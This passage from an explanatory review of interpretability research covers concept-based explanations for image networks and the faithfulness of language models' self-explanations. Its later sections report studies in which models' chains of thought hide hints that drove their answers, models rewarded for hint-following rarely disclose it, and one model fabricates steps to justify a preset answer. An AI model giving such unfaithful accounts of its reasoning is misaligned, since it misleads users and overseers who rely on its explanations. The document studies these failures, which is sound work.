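Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and reject a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This test removed a false result in which dots seemed to matter for zebras. Some of the remaining results for two widely used image networks were expected, such as a link between red and fire engines, while others exposed biases, such as a link between the concept "female" and the label "apron".

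The TCAV paper also tested the method on networks whose behaviour could be checked. The researchers printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. Testing the networks on pictures without captions showed how far each had relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps picked the more important cue only 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. This is good evidence for TCAV, but a printed word and a photographed cab are easier to tell apart than most concepts.

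### Concepts that a network encodes but doesn't use

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose a layer has two units. Background clutter raises both equally, and stripes raise only the first, which is the direction (1, 0). Subtracting the second unit from the first cancels the clutter and leaves the stripes, so the classifier learns the direction (0.71, −0.71).

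Now suppose the zebra score equals the second unit's activity, so stripes can't affect it. Moving along the chosen direction still lowers the second unit's activity, and therefore the score, for every picture. TCAV gives a score of 0, as if stripes always counted against "zebra". Repeating the procedure wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each run would find much the same direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that standard concept vectors can give arbitrary TCAV scores in this way when a network is insensitive to the concept. In the example, the direction (1, 0), in which stripes move the activations, would correctly show no effect.

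The examples that define a concept may share other features. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that a direction for "building" also responded to sky, and one for "car" to roads. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a concept's vectors can also have different effects in different layers, overlap with those of other concepts, or depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

Many researchers use a simpler test, the *linear probe*, which measures only how accurately a simple classifier can read a concept from a layer. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that this test can be misleading. They trained networks to recognise skin cancer from photographs, after adding an artificial microscope lens to a chosen share of the melanoma pictures. One network never saw the lens in training, so it can't have learned to use it as a sign of melanoma. When they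 tested this network on sets of pictures in which the lens and melanoma were increasingly correlated, the probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12 per cent of the total importance the probe assigned to all the concepts and labels. Scores based on concept activation vectors also stayed high.

The ICON method divides the variation in a layer's activity among all the listed concepts and the label together. It assigns any shared variation to the strongest contributor and reports how much remains unexplained. In the last two layers of this network, it attributed less than 1 per cent of the variation to the lens. ICON also showed that the early layers encoded the lens whether or not the network had seen it in training, since it was in the picture. In the network that had never seen the lens, this encoding had largely disappeared by the fourth layer before the output.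 In a network trained with the lens on 40 per cent of melanoma pictures, the lens remained important all the way to the output.

The layer therefore encoded the lens in both networks, but only the second could have predicted melanoma because of the lens. Someone who relied on the probe would have mistaken evidence that the layer encodes the lens for evidence that the prediction depends on it. ICON can miss concepts that a layer encodes in a complicated way, and it doesn't change anything in the network. Its result is convincing here because the researchers had controlled what each network learned.

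Intervening on a concept gives more direct evidence that the network uses it. *Why Fake?* (2026) tested a detector of faked images by splitting its activation into a base and a set of concept strengths, then combining one image's base with another image's strengths. In 87 per cent of cases, the detector gave the same label as it had given the image that supplied the strengths. This indicates that the label depends mostly on the strengths, though it doesn't test whether each concept has the right name.

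### Networks that must predict the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, made named concepts part of the model's computation. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part, g, turns an input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), and a second part, f, computes the answer from those concepts alone, ŷ = f(ĉ). For a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is a grade for the severity of arthritis. A radiologist can change the value for "bone spur", rerun f and see whether the grade changes. Koh and colleagues stress that this shows the effect of changing the model's prediction of the concept, not the effect of changing the patient's knee.

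The requirement had little effect on accuracy. The best bottleneck models graded X-rays slightly more accurately than a standard network. For photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model used 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and got 19.9 per cent wrong, compared with 17.5 per cent for a standard network. It mislabelled about 3 per cent of the concepts. Linear probes on the standard network mislabelled about 9 per cent, so the standard network had not learned the same concepts on its own.

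The network has to compute its answer from the concepts, but a number labelled "black wings" need not stand for black wings, as with the named modules described earlier. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow counted as having them. A network could then predict "black wings" correctly from a photograph that hid the wings, by recognising a crow from its head. Its explanation would present the wings as evidence for "crow", although the network had identified the crow first.

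### Leakage

A concept prediction can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encoded a basketball team's name in the concept "young" because the team's name helped it predict "male".

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, measured the effect with concepts that should have been useless. Their model had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The researchers had removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". They trained the first part of the model to predict the concepts before training the second part to tell odd from even. The model should have got 50 per cent right,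 but it got 69 per cent.

The second part could predict whether a digit was odd because the first part produced probabilities. The probabilities for 4 and 5 varied slightly from picture to picture, following the main way in which the digits' shapes varied. Shape is a good clue to whether a digit is odd, so the second part learned to use these small differences. A reader given an explanation that listed the two concepts would learn only that the digit was neither a 4 nor a 5, which is true of every picture and doesn't help explain the answer.

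Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment by the same researchers, the answer depended on three independent quantities, but the bottleneck model had named concepts for only two. Each model's score was how often it ranked a random positive example above a random negative one. A network that used the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875, while the bottleneck model scored 0.999. Its two concept predictions evidently carried information about the third quantity.

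Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turned this into a general measure. For concept i, leakage about the answer y is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept's value reduces that uncertainty. The formula subtracts the information that the true value cᵢ gives about the answer from the information that the predicted value ĉᵢ gives. In the digit experiment, the true values give no information about whether a digit is odd or even, so any such information in the predictions is leakage.

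High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models trained on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. Both predicted the concepts and the answers almost perfectly. When the researchers replaced the predicted concepts with the true values, one model lost no accuracy, but the other's fell 67 percentage points below what the true concepts could support, so it must have relied on other information in its concept predictions. A low leakage score doesn't show that a model relies on its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports one type of model that had almost no leakage only because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

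One remedy for leakage is to round each prediction to "yes" or "no" before the second part receives it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes such models, and Parisini and colleagues treat them as free of leakage by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident because they found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could carry a surprising amount of information about digits. Rounding also wouldn't help with the crow whose wings are out of view.

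*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. With only 22 of the bird concepts, a strict bottleneck model identified 48 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 73 per cent for a model with 500 additional unnamed units. Espinosa Zarlenga had trained the second model to answer correctly when given the true concept values, so correcting a concept still improved its answers. Of the five units that counted most towards each species, it shared an average of 4.3 with the strict model, compared with 4.5 shared by two strict models trained separately.

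This shows that a model can leak and still use its named concepts much as a strict model does. It may then be true that the model classified a bird as a crow partly because of its black wings. But the unnamed units supplied the extra 26 percentage points of accuracy, so the claim that originally made the design attractive, that the model decides from the named concepts alone, would be false.

### Concepts that a program finds

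Researchers who choose the concepts may leave out the ones that matter. Unsupervised methods avoid this by searching a network's activations for recurring directions. They show users example pictures for each direction and a score for its importance to a label. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) argues that the usual tests have made such explanations look more faithful than they are.

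Kumar and Ahuja began by checking the tests themselves. An explanation made from the network's own final-layer weights should get a perfect score, one with random importance numbers should score lower, and one with random directions as well should score lowest. The table gives the percentage of pictures for which each test recovered the network's top label from the explanation. ICE and ConceptSHAP are earlier methods that came with their own tests, and SURF is Kumar and Ahuja's replacement for those tests.

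| Test | Network's own weights | Random importance | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9 | 9 | 98 |
| ICE's | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| SURF | 100 | 97.5 | 1 |

The two earlier tests don't use the importance numbers, so randomising them doesn't change the results. ConceptSHAP's test also trains an extra network, with about a million weights, to recover the answer from the concepts. That network can apparently recover the answer even from random directions, which users reading the explanation could not do.

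SURF uses only what the explanation provides. It multiplies each concept's strength in the picture by its importance for a label and adds the products:

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the strength of concept k, αᵢₖ is its importance for label i, and ŷᵢ is the estimated score for that label. Even with random importance numbers, the estimate gave the right top label 97.5 per cent of the time, so Kumar and Ahuja also compare the probabilities of all the labels. Their error measure is 0 if the estimated probabilities match the network's and 1 if they don't overlap at all. It rose from 0 with the network's own weights to 0.86 with random importance numbers and 0.88 with everything random.

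They then tested seven popular methods, allowing each five concepts per label. On pictures of everyday objects, the errors ranged from 0.20 for sparse autoencoders to 0.93 for a method called CDISCO. Another method, CRAFT, recovered the right top label for 91 per cent of pictures, but its error of 0.88 was about the same as that of a completely random explanation. Allowing more concepts helped only some methods.

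One reason for the poor results is that most of the methods find a label's concepts using only pictures with that label, so their estimates for other labels are inaccurate. SURF is therefore a harsh test of an explanation meant only to show why the "dog" score was high, but a fair test of one meant to show why the network answered "dog" and not "wolf". SURF covers only the final layer. It also doesn't check what people call the concepts, and the explanation with the perfect score consisted of the network's weights, which nobody had named.

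*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that doesn't need such estimates because users can trace each concept's contribution to the output. Someone still has to establish that each concept's name fits what the concept responds to.

### Logic rules over concepts

Rules can also be written in terms of concepts, as in "beak and claw, therefore bird". Geng, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models*, extract such rules with a system called VisionLogic. For each unit in a network's last layer, the system sets a threshold and defines a statement that is true of a picture if the unit's activity passes the threshold. The statements true of a picture form its rule, and a label's rule joins the patterns found in the label's training pictures with "or".

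To name a statement, the system covers part of a picture with random noise and checks whether the statement becomes false. It also checks that the same part, surrounded by only noise, is enough to make the statement true. People then look at the parts found in many pictures and decide what they have in common. This is better evidence than a unit often being active when a beak is present, but random noise is as unnatural as the grey squares used in earlier experiments.

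Geng and colleagues measured VisionLogic's fidelity on 50,000 photographs. It agreed with the network on 62 to 72 per cent of them, depending on the network, which is far above chance but leaves more than a quarter of the decisions unmatched. The system achieved these figures by choosing the label whose most typical statements best matched the picture, because the rules fitted new pictures poorly when applied exactly. Even for the network with the simplest rules, an average picture needed nine or ten statements and an average label involved 567.

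The names did not affect the measured agreement, which would be the same if every statement had only a number. Some names are also doubtful. Statement 1878 was true of both foxes' ears and the tops of churches, perhaps because both are triangular. In that case, "It has fox's ears" would misdescribe what the unit detects, even if the rule predicted the network's answer correctly.

Other systems get neater rules by departing further from the original network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which replaces a network's last layer with units trained to be clearly on or off, so its rules describe the modified system. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026), experts write the rules in advance, and a program ranks them by how well they fit the classifier's predicted label and concepts.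 Such a rule may give an expert's good reasons for a label that the classifier reached in another way.

### Concepts that people have no word for

All these methods work best when a network uses concepts that people can already name. Kim and colleagues ended their TCAV paper by suggesting that concepts from a network with superhuman abilities might help people improve their own abilities. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing itself and became stronger than any human player.

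"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts, represented as directions that separated the lines of play AlphaZero preferred from those it rejected. The paper kept a concept only if the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, and if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero played better after training on positions that illustrated it. Four grandmasters then tried to solve some of these positions, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

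Expert players therefore seem able to learn the concepts, although four people is a small sample and practice alone can improve a player's results. It is less certain that the grandmasters learned the concepts AlphaZero used. A grandmaster could find AlphaZero's moves for different reasons, much as novices matched the professional chick sexers by following a rule that the professionals may never have applied. A stricter test would show the players new positions, ask them whether the concept was present, and compare their answers with AlphaZero's activations.

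Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words will often fit a machine's concepts badly. They propose coining new words that are general enough to apply in many situations and precise enough to convey something definite. To show how this could work, they added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One word made the model's answers longer, and another made them more varied. But people already understand length and variety, so these examples show that a model can learn a new word for a human idea, which is easier than teaching people a word for an idea that only the model has.

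A human-style explanation can use a concept that people have to learn first. Chess players once had to learn what a fork was, and "he lost because of a fork" is now an ordinary explanation. A word names a usable concept if people who have learned it can tell when it applies to a new case, without consulting the network, and largely agree with one another. By that standard, "statement 1878" is only a label for a unit. A word for the pointed shape that foxes' ears and church tops share could name a usable concept, and it might describe the unit better than either existing name. No word could do this for the imperceptible patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs of frogs, because even if researchers named one of those patterns, they would still need a computer to detect it in a picture.

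## The explanations language models give of their own answers

People can ask a language model to explain its answer, whereas an image classifier outputs only a label and people have to construct the explanation themselves. The model's reply, called a *self-explanation*, usually includes a few considerations and an account of how they led to the answer, much as a person's would. Self-explanations are easy to get and require no access to the network's activations, but it is hard to know how far to trust them.

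### How a model produces an explanation

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it processes all the text so far, gives every possible next token a probability, and adds one of the more likely ones. Suppose a model has answered "yes" when asked whether an employee will soon resign, and the user then asks why. The model produces its explanation the same way, by continuing a text that now contains the question, the answer and the request for a reason.

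Developers train language models to imitate human writing and then to produce replies that people rate highly. Neither kind of training normally checks a model's explanation against the computation that produced its answer. A model trained on thousands of articles about why people leave their jobs could write a good explanation for a prediction that an employee will quit, even if someone else had made the prediction. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own judgements in much the same way, using shared beliefs about cause and effect.

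Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, in which the computation for each new token can draw on activations from earlier tokens, including those that led to the answer. Information about the decision could therefore reach the explanation, but nothing forces the model to use it. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that models have no access to the process behind their answers, but this is too strong as a claim about their design.

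A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm, a model might first write that the third side is 13 cm, then add the three lengths to get 30 cm. When it adds them, the 13 is already part of the text it is processing. A chain of thought can therefore be part of the computation that produces the answer, whereas an explanation written afterwards cannot. But a model may also determine its answer before it writes the first step, or give an answer that doesn't depend on the steps it wrote.

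Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before replying. The reply often contains its own explanation, which may disagree with the chain of thought. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote in its chain of thought that its answer was a guess, then made a seemingly well-reasoned case for option C in its reply. Such mismatches became more common when the researchers told models to skip or shorten their reasoning.

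### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues established the usual way of testing these explanations in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions after several worked examples, and reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. The models often chose that letter for the new question too, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the explanations never mentioned the order of the options and instead gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

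In 2025 Anthropic ran a similar test on two reasoning models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers added hints to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, or fake metadata containing an answer. They first checked that a hint had influenced the model's answer, then looked for any mention of the hint in the chain of thought. Claude's chains mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and R1's 39 per cent. For more troubling hints, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer, the rates were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1.

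The chains of thought that omitted the hints were on average much longer than those that mentioned them, so the models were not leaving the hints out to save space. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test scenarios they mentioned the hint in less than 2 per cent of cases. Anthropic illustrates this with a question about which of four things increases the risk of cancer, with a hint that the answer is fish. In its chain of thought, the model argues at length for fish and never mentions the hint.

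Training Claude to rely more on its reasoning in difficult mathematics and coding problems at first made it mention the hints it used more often, but the rate levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another. Anthropic notes that its test questions were easy enough to answer without a chain of thought. A model that has to write out its steps to solve a problem may be less able to omit the real ones. Newer models also follow wrong hints less often, which leaves researchers with fewer cases to examine.

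### Incomplete and unfaithful chains of thought

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that every explanation in words leaves something out, so a missing hint might make a chain of thought incomplete without making it unfaithful. They tested this on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains failed the hint test in every setting. When they replaced the whole of a failed chain with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in as many as 60 per cent in one. Where the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it even though it never mentioned the hint.

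Zaman and Srivastava also found that part of a hint's influence could pass through a chain of thought that didn't mention it. In the cancer example, the hint might lead the model to write an argument for fish, and the argument might then lead it to answer "fish". The written steps would be part of the computation, but a reader who took the argument as the whole reason would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint.

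Another of their results is less convincing. They had models write many chains for the same question and estimated the chance that at least one in a given number would mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model reached nearly 90 per cent with 16 attempts, which they take as a sign that single chains are merely incomplete. However, if each chain had only a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, 16 independent attempts would still have about an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one mention (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and users normally read only one chain. For hints in metadata or marked with black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

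Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, but they consider any substantial unfaithfulness dangerous. They ask four things of a chain of thought: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, no critical cause may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. Soundness seems out of place, since a chain of thought that accurately reported bad reasoning would fail that condition, and they concede that it isn't strictly required.

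Some failures are visible in the text. In one case, a model wrongly calculated the long side of a triangle with other sides of 5 and 12 as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without comment. Following the written calculation would give a perimeter of 33, not 30, so the 13 must have come from something other than the written steps. Other failures can't be detected from the text, as when a model adds two numbers by one method and describes another. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model appeared to calculate an intermediate value of 0.8 and derive 4 from it, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and chosen 0.8 to fit.

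Researchers still often treat a chain of thought as a true account of the model's reasoning. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7 per cent based a central claim on this assumption. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so. These figures are approximate because a language model, GPT-4o, classified the papers from excerpts.

The faithfulness of chains of thought probably varies from case to case. Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested Claude models in 2023 by cutting their chains short, rewording them and inserting mistakes. In its review of such tests, *Lie to Me* (2026) describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and chain structure. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) adds that a model may follow a mistake inserted into its chain of thought even when it doesn't need the chain. The paper tests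 for this by inserting errors, and concludes that the chain's causal role depends on how difficult the task is.

### Concepts that models cite and concepts that change their answers

Hint tests look for one artificial cause at a time. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) instead compared all the concepts a model's explanations cited with all those that changed its answers. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations often cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

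To measure how much a concept matters, Matton and colleagues compare the model's answers before and after changing it:

D = Σ P′(y) ln[P′(y) / P(y)], summed over the possible answers y

Here P(y) is the probability of answer y to the original question, and P′(y) is its probability after the change. If the change doesn't affect the probabilities, D is 0. For the nursing candidates, swapping the genders gives 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42. When a concept could take several other values, its effect is the average of D over them. Each concept is also scored by how often the explanations cite it, which for gender is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between effect and citation frequency across all the concepts in a question.

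The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical exams, with 50 responses to each question. Scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 for the social questions and from 0.30 to 0.50 for the medical ones. The scores are imprecise because there were so few questions. The highest, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, could plausibly lie between 0.42 and 1.

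Users can learn more from the pattern of omissions than from the score. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asked which man was generally incompetent. All three models almost always answered that this was undetermined, and the two GPT models' explanations cited the question's ambiguity. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, which left the question just as ambiguous, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had contributed to the cautious answer, perhaps because developers train models to avoid harmful stereotypes. GPT-3.5 still scored 0.72 on this question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had the largest effect.

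One medical question was about a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. The table shows some of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results. Its faithfulness score on this question was −0.27.

| Detail of the case | Effect on the answer | Explanations that cited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
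| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor who read these explanations would learn which details can justify a treatment, but not that the patient's mental state influenced the model's choice most.

### Predicting a model's answers from its explanations

If an explanation describes how a model decides, it should help readers predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model answers a question and explains its answer. Another language model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a slightly different question. It predicts the first model's answer to the new question, once without the explanation and once with it. The first model then answers the new question, which shows whether the predictions were right.

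The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The five predictors were other models or versions of the same ones. The 7,000 counterfactual inputs came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and whether employees would resign. In six of them, the original and new questions described two existing cases from the dataset that differed in at most two features. Matton and colleagues had used a language model to change one concept at a time, which can produce impossible people, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, which the researchers generated separately.

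The measure is called *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the predictors' accuracy with and without the explanation. If explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or a third, so a third of the errors have disappeared. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means that the explanations lowered accuracy.

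Explanations improved predictions for all 18 models. NSG ranged from 11 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 37 per cent for one of the small Gemma models. For GPT-5.2, the predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5 to 82.1 per cent, an NSG of 35 per cent. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining error. A predictor that always chose Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have scored 78 per cent, but the measured score was 36.

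The gain depends partly on the predictor. Without explanations, the predictors too often predicted that the answer would change. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, did so in 35 per cent of cases in which the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 18 per cent. Stronger predictors made this mistake less often and gained less. By the formula above, the gain was 34 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 23 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate predictor. The same explanations might therefore have a lower NSG with a better predictor.

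The averages also combine subjects with very different results. NSG was 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for the moral dilemmas. One Gemma model scored −30 per cent on the dilemmas, which means its explanations made the predictors worse at predicting its answers.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. Depending on the model, 5 to 15 per cent of explanations met this definition. The explanations did not cause all of these errors, because in some cases the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

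One of the moral dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. A self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, GPT-5.2 should still have continued under that principle, but it chose to swerve, so the four men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. This suggests that the models favoured saving the women, but each model answered each question only once, so confirming this would require repeated trials like those with the nursing candidates.

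In the income dataset, misleading explanations were more common when the two questions differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most of the failures come from the difficulty of describing complicated criteria, not from an attempt to conceal bias.

### Self-knowledge and the advantage of explaining oneself

A sensible account of what causes heart disease might help a reader predict the answers of any sensible model, no matter who wrote the account. Mayne and colleagues therefore tested whether the models' own explanations had any special value by replacing each one with an explanation from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows the average NSG for the three largest or most capable models in each family.

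| Family | Own explanations | Explanations from other families |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, predictors anticipated a model's answers better from its own explanations than from replacements, even when the replacements came from stronger models. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee with a low salary would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low pay and junior position given her age and education. When the researchers gave her a longer time at the company and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they read each model's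 own explanation, and both wrong when the researchers swapped the explanations.

Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A stronger model should write better explanations, so if a weaker model's explanation of itself is more useful than the stronger model's, it presumably contains something particular to the weaker model. That information could come from the chain of thought, which a reasoning model can repeat in its explanation. This can't be the only source, because the Gemma models write no separate chain of thought, and GPT-5.2 kept an advantage of 8.9 percentage points with its reasoning turned off.

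But each outside model had explained its own answer rather than the first model's, and Claude's explanation may have been perfectly accurate about Claude. The results show that explanations are partly specific to the models that write them, but not that a well-informed observer would do worse than the model itself. In a stricter test, like the one Morris and colleagues gave their human observers, an outside model would see many of the first model's answers and have to work out the criteria.

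Replacement explanations from other models gave predictors between 88 and 95 per cent of the benefit of the models' own explanations, so most of what the predictors learned could come from another model's explanation.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, reached a similar conclusion with 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. Llama-3-8B's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about its own answers by 24.0 percentage points, and of predictions about two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. Much of the benefit seems to come from information about the passage. For example, one chain included the statement that the passage didn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, which practically answers a question about when that office was founded.

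Explanations that the models wrote after answering raised accuracy by only about 3 to 4 points. An outside method raised it by 10 to 17 points. It altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most affected the answer, then inserted that sentence into a fixed template. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen models' short explanations helped more than their chains of thought, which were about five times as long. The findings may differ because predicting whether a model will diagnose heart disease requires a criterion that applies to the next patient, whereas predicting an answer about a passage mostly requires facts from the passage.

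In *Looking Inward* (2025), Felix Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions about itself with those of a better-informed outside observer. They trained the model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, for example whether its reply to a prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first model's behaviour. The first model was better at predicting itself, and its predictions remained accurate after the researchers changed how it behaved. This is stronger evidence of self-knowledge, but the result held only for simple tasks. A model could also predict its reply by partly computing it, without having information about why it would reply that way.

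### Edits that should change the answer

Researchers can also ask a model to edit the input to show what its answer depends on. In a *counterfactual self-explanation*, the model labels a text and then edits it as little as possible so that its own label would change. The researchers give it the edited text and check whether the label changes. This kind of explanation is easier to test than a paragraph of reasons because it specifies a change that should alter the label.

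In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, with 1 billion to more than 70 billion weights, to edit texts so that the models' own labels would change. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and whether one sentence followed from another. Larger models succeeded much more often, with the success rate rising by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Their edits also fell more often on words that people had marked as evidence for the correct label.

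A model can pass this test without much self-knowledge. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" will reverse the label that almost any competent model gives a film review, so a large model could pass just by understanding reviews. A harder test is to find the smallest change that works, which depends on the point at which a particular model switches labels. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), Harry Mayne and colleagues found that models could usually change their answers, but made much larger edits than necessary. When asked for minimal edits, the models tended to make changes too small to work.

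The prompt can also make an explanation seem more human while making it less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues had models first identify the main reason for a label and then edit the corresponding words. The edits became smaller and agreed better with human judgements about which words mattered, but they didn't reliably change the models' labels.

### Consistency without a shared computation

Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank objected in 2024 that tests of this kind measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. Suppose a model predicts that an employee will leave and cites her short time at the company. One model might produce the answer from an internal state representing her time there, and draw on that same state for the explanation. Another might have a learned association between short service and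 resignations that influences both the answer and the explanation, with no information passing from the computation of the answer to the explanation. The two models could give identical answers and explanations for every employee, so no test based only on inputs and outputs could distinguish them.

How much the origin of an explanation matters depends on what the explanation claims. A claim such as "It would have predicted that she would stay if she had worked there longer" is true or false however the explanation was produced, so a consistent model can be right about what its answers depend on. Claims about the model's steps or internal states need other evidence, as they do when the explanation consists of feature scores.

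Parcalabescu and Frank proposed calculating Shapley values for the words of the question twice, once for the answer and once for the explanation, and comparing the results. If the answer depends heavily on a word that has no effect on the explanation, there is reason to doubt that the explanation is faithful. A close match is weaker evidence of faithfulness, since the two computations could use the same words in different ways.

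Even claims about dependence need more care with language models than with simpler models. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model's answer may change because of a comma or a capital letter, and may vary between runs on the same text. If an answer changes after someone rewrites a question to alter a patient's age, the new wording may be responsible rather than the age. Researchers can account for random variation by repeating each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did, and for the effect of wording by also rewording the question without changing the age. Mayne and colleagues reduced the effect of wording by generating their questions from fixed templates.

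Removing information can mislead too. A model may still label a review as positive after someone has deleted every word that expresses an opinion, perhaps because its training data covered the film. That doesn't prove the deleted words had no influence on the original label, as with the imaginary network that needed only ears or a tail.

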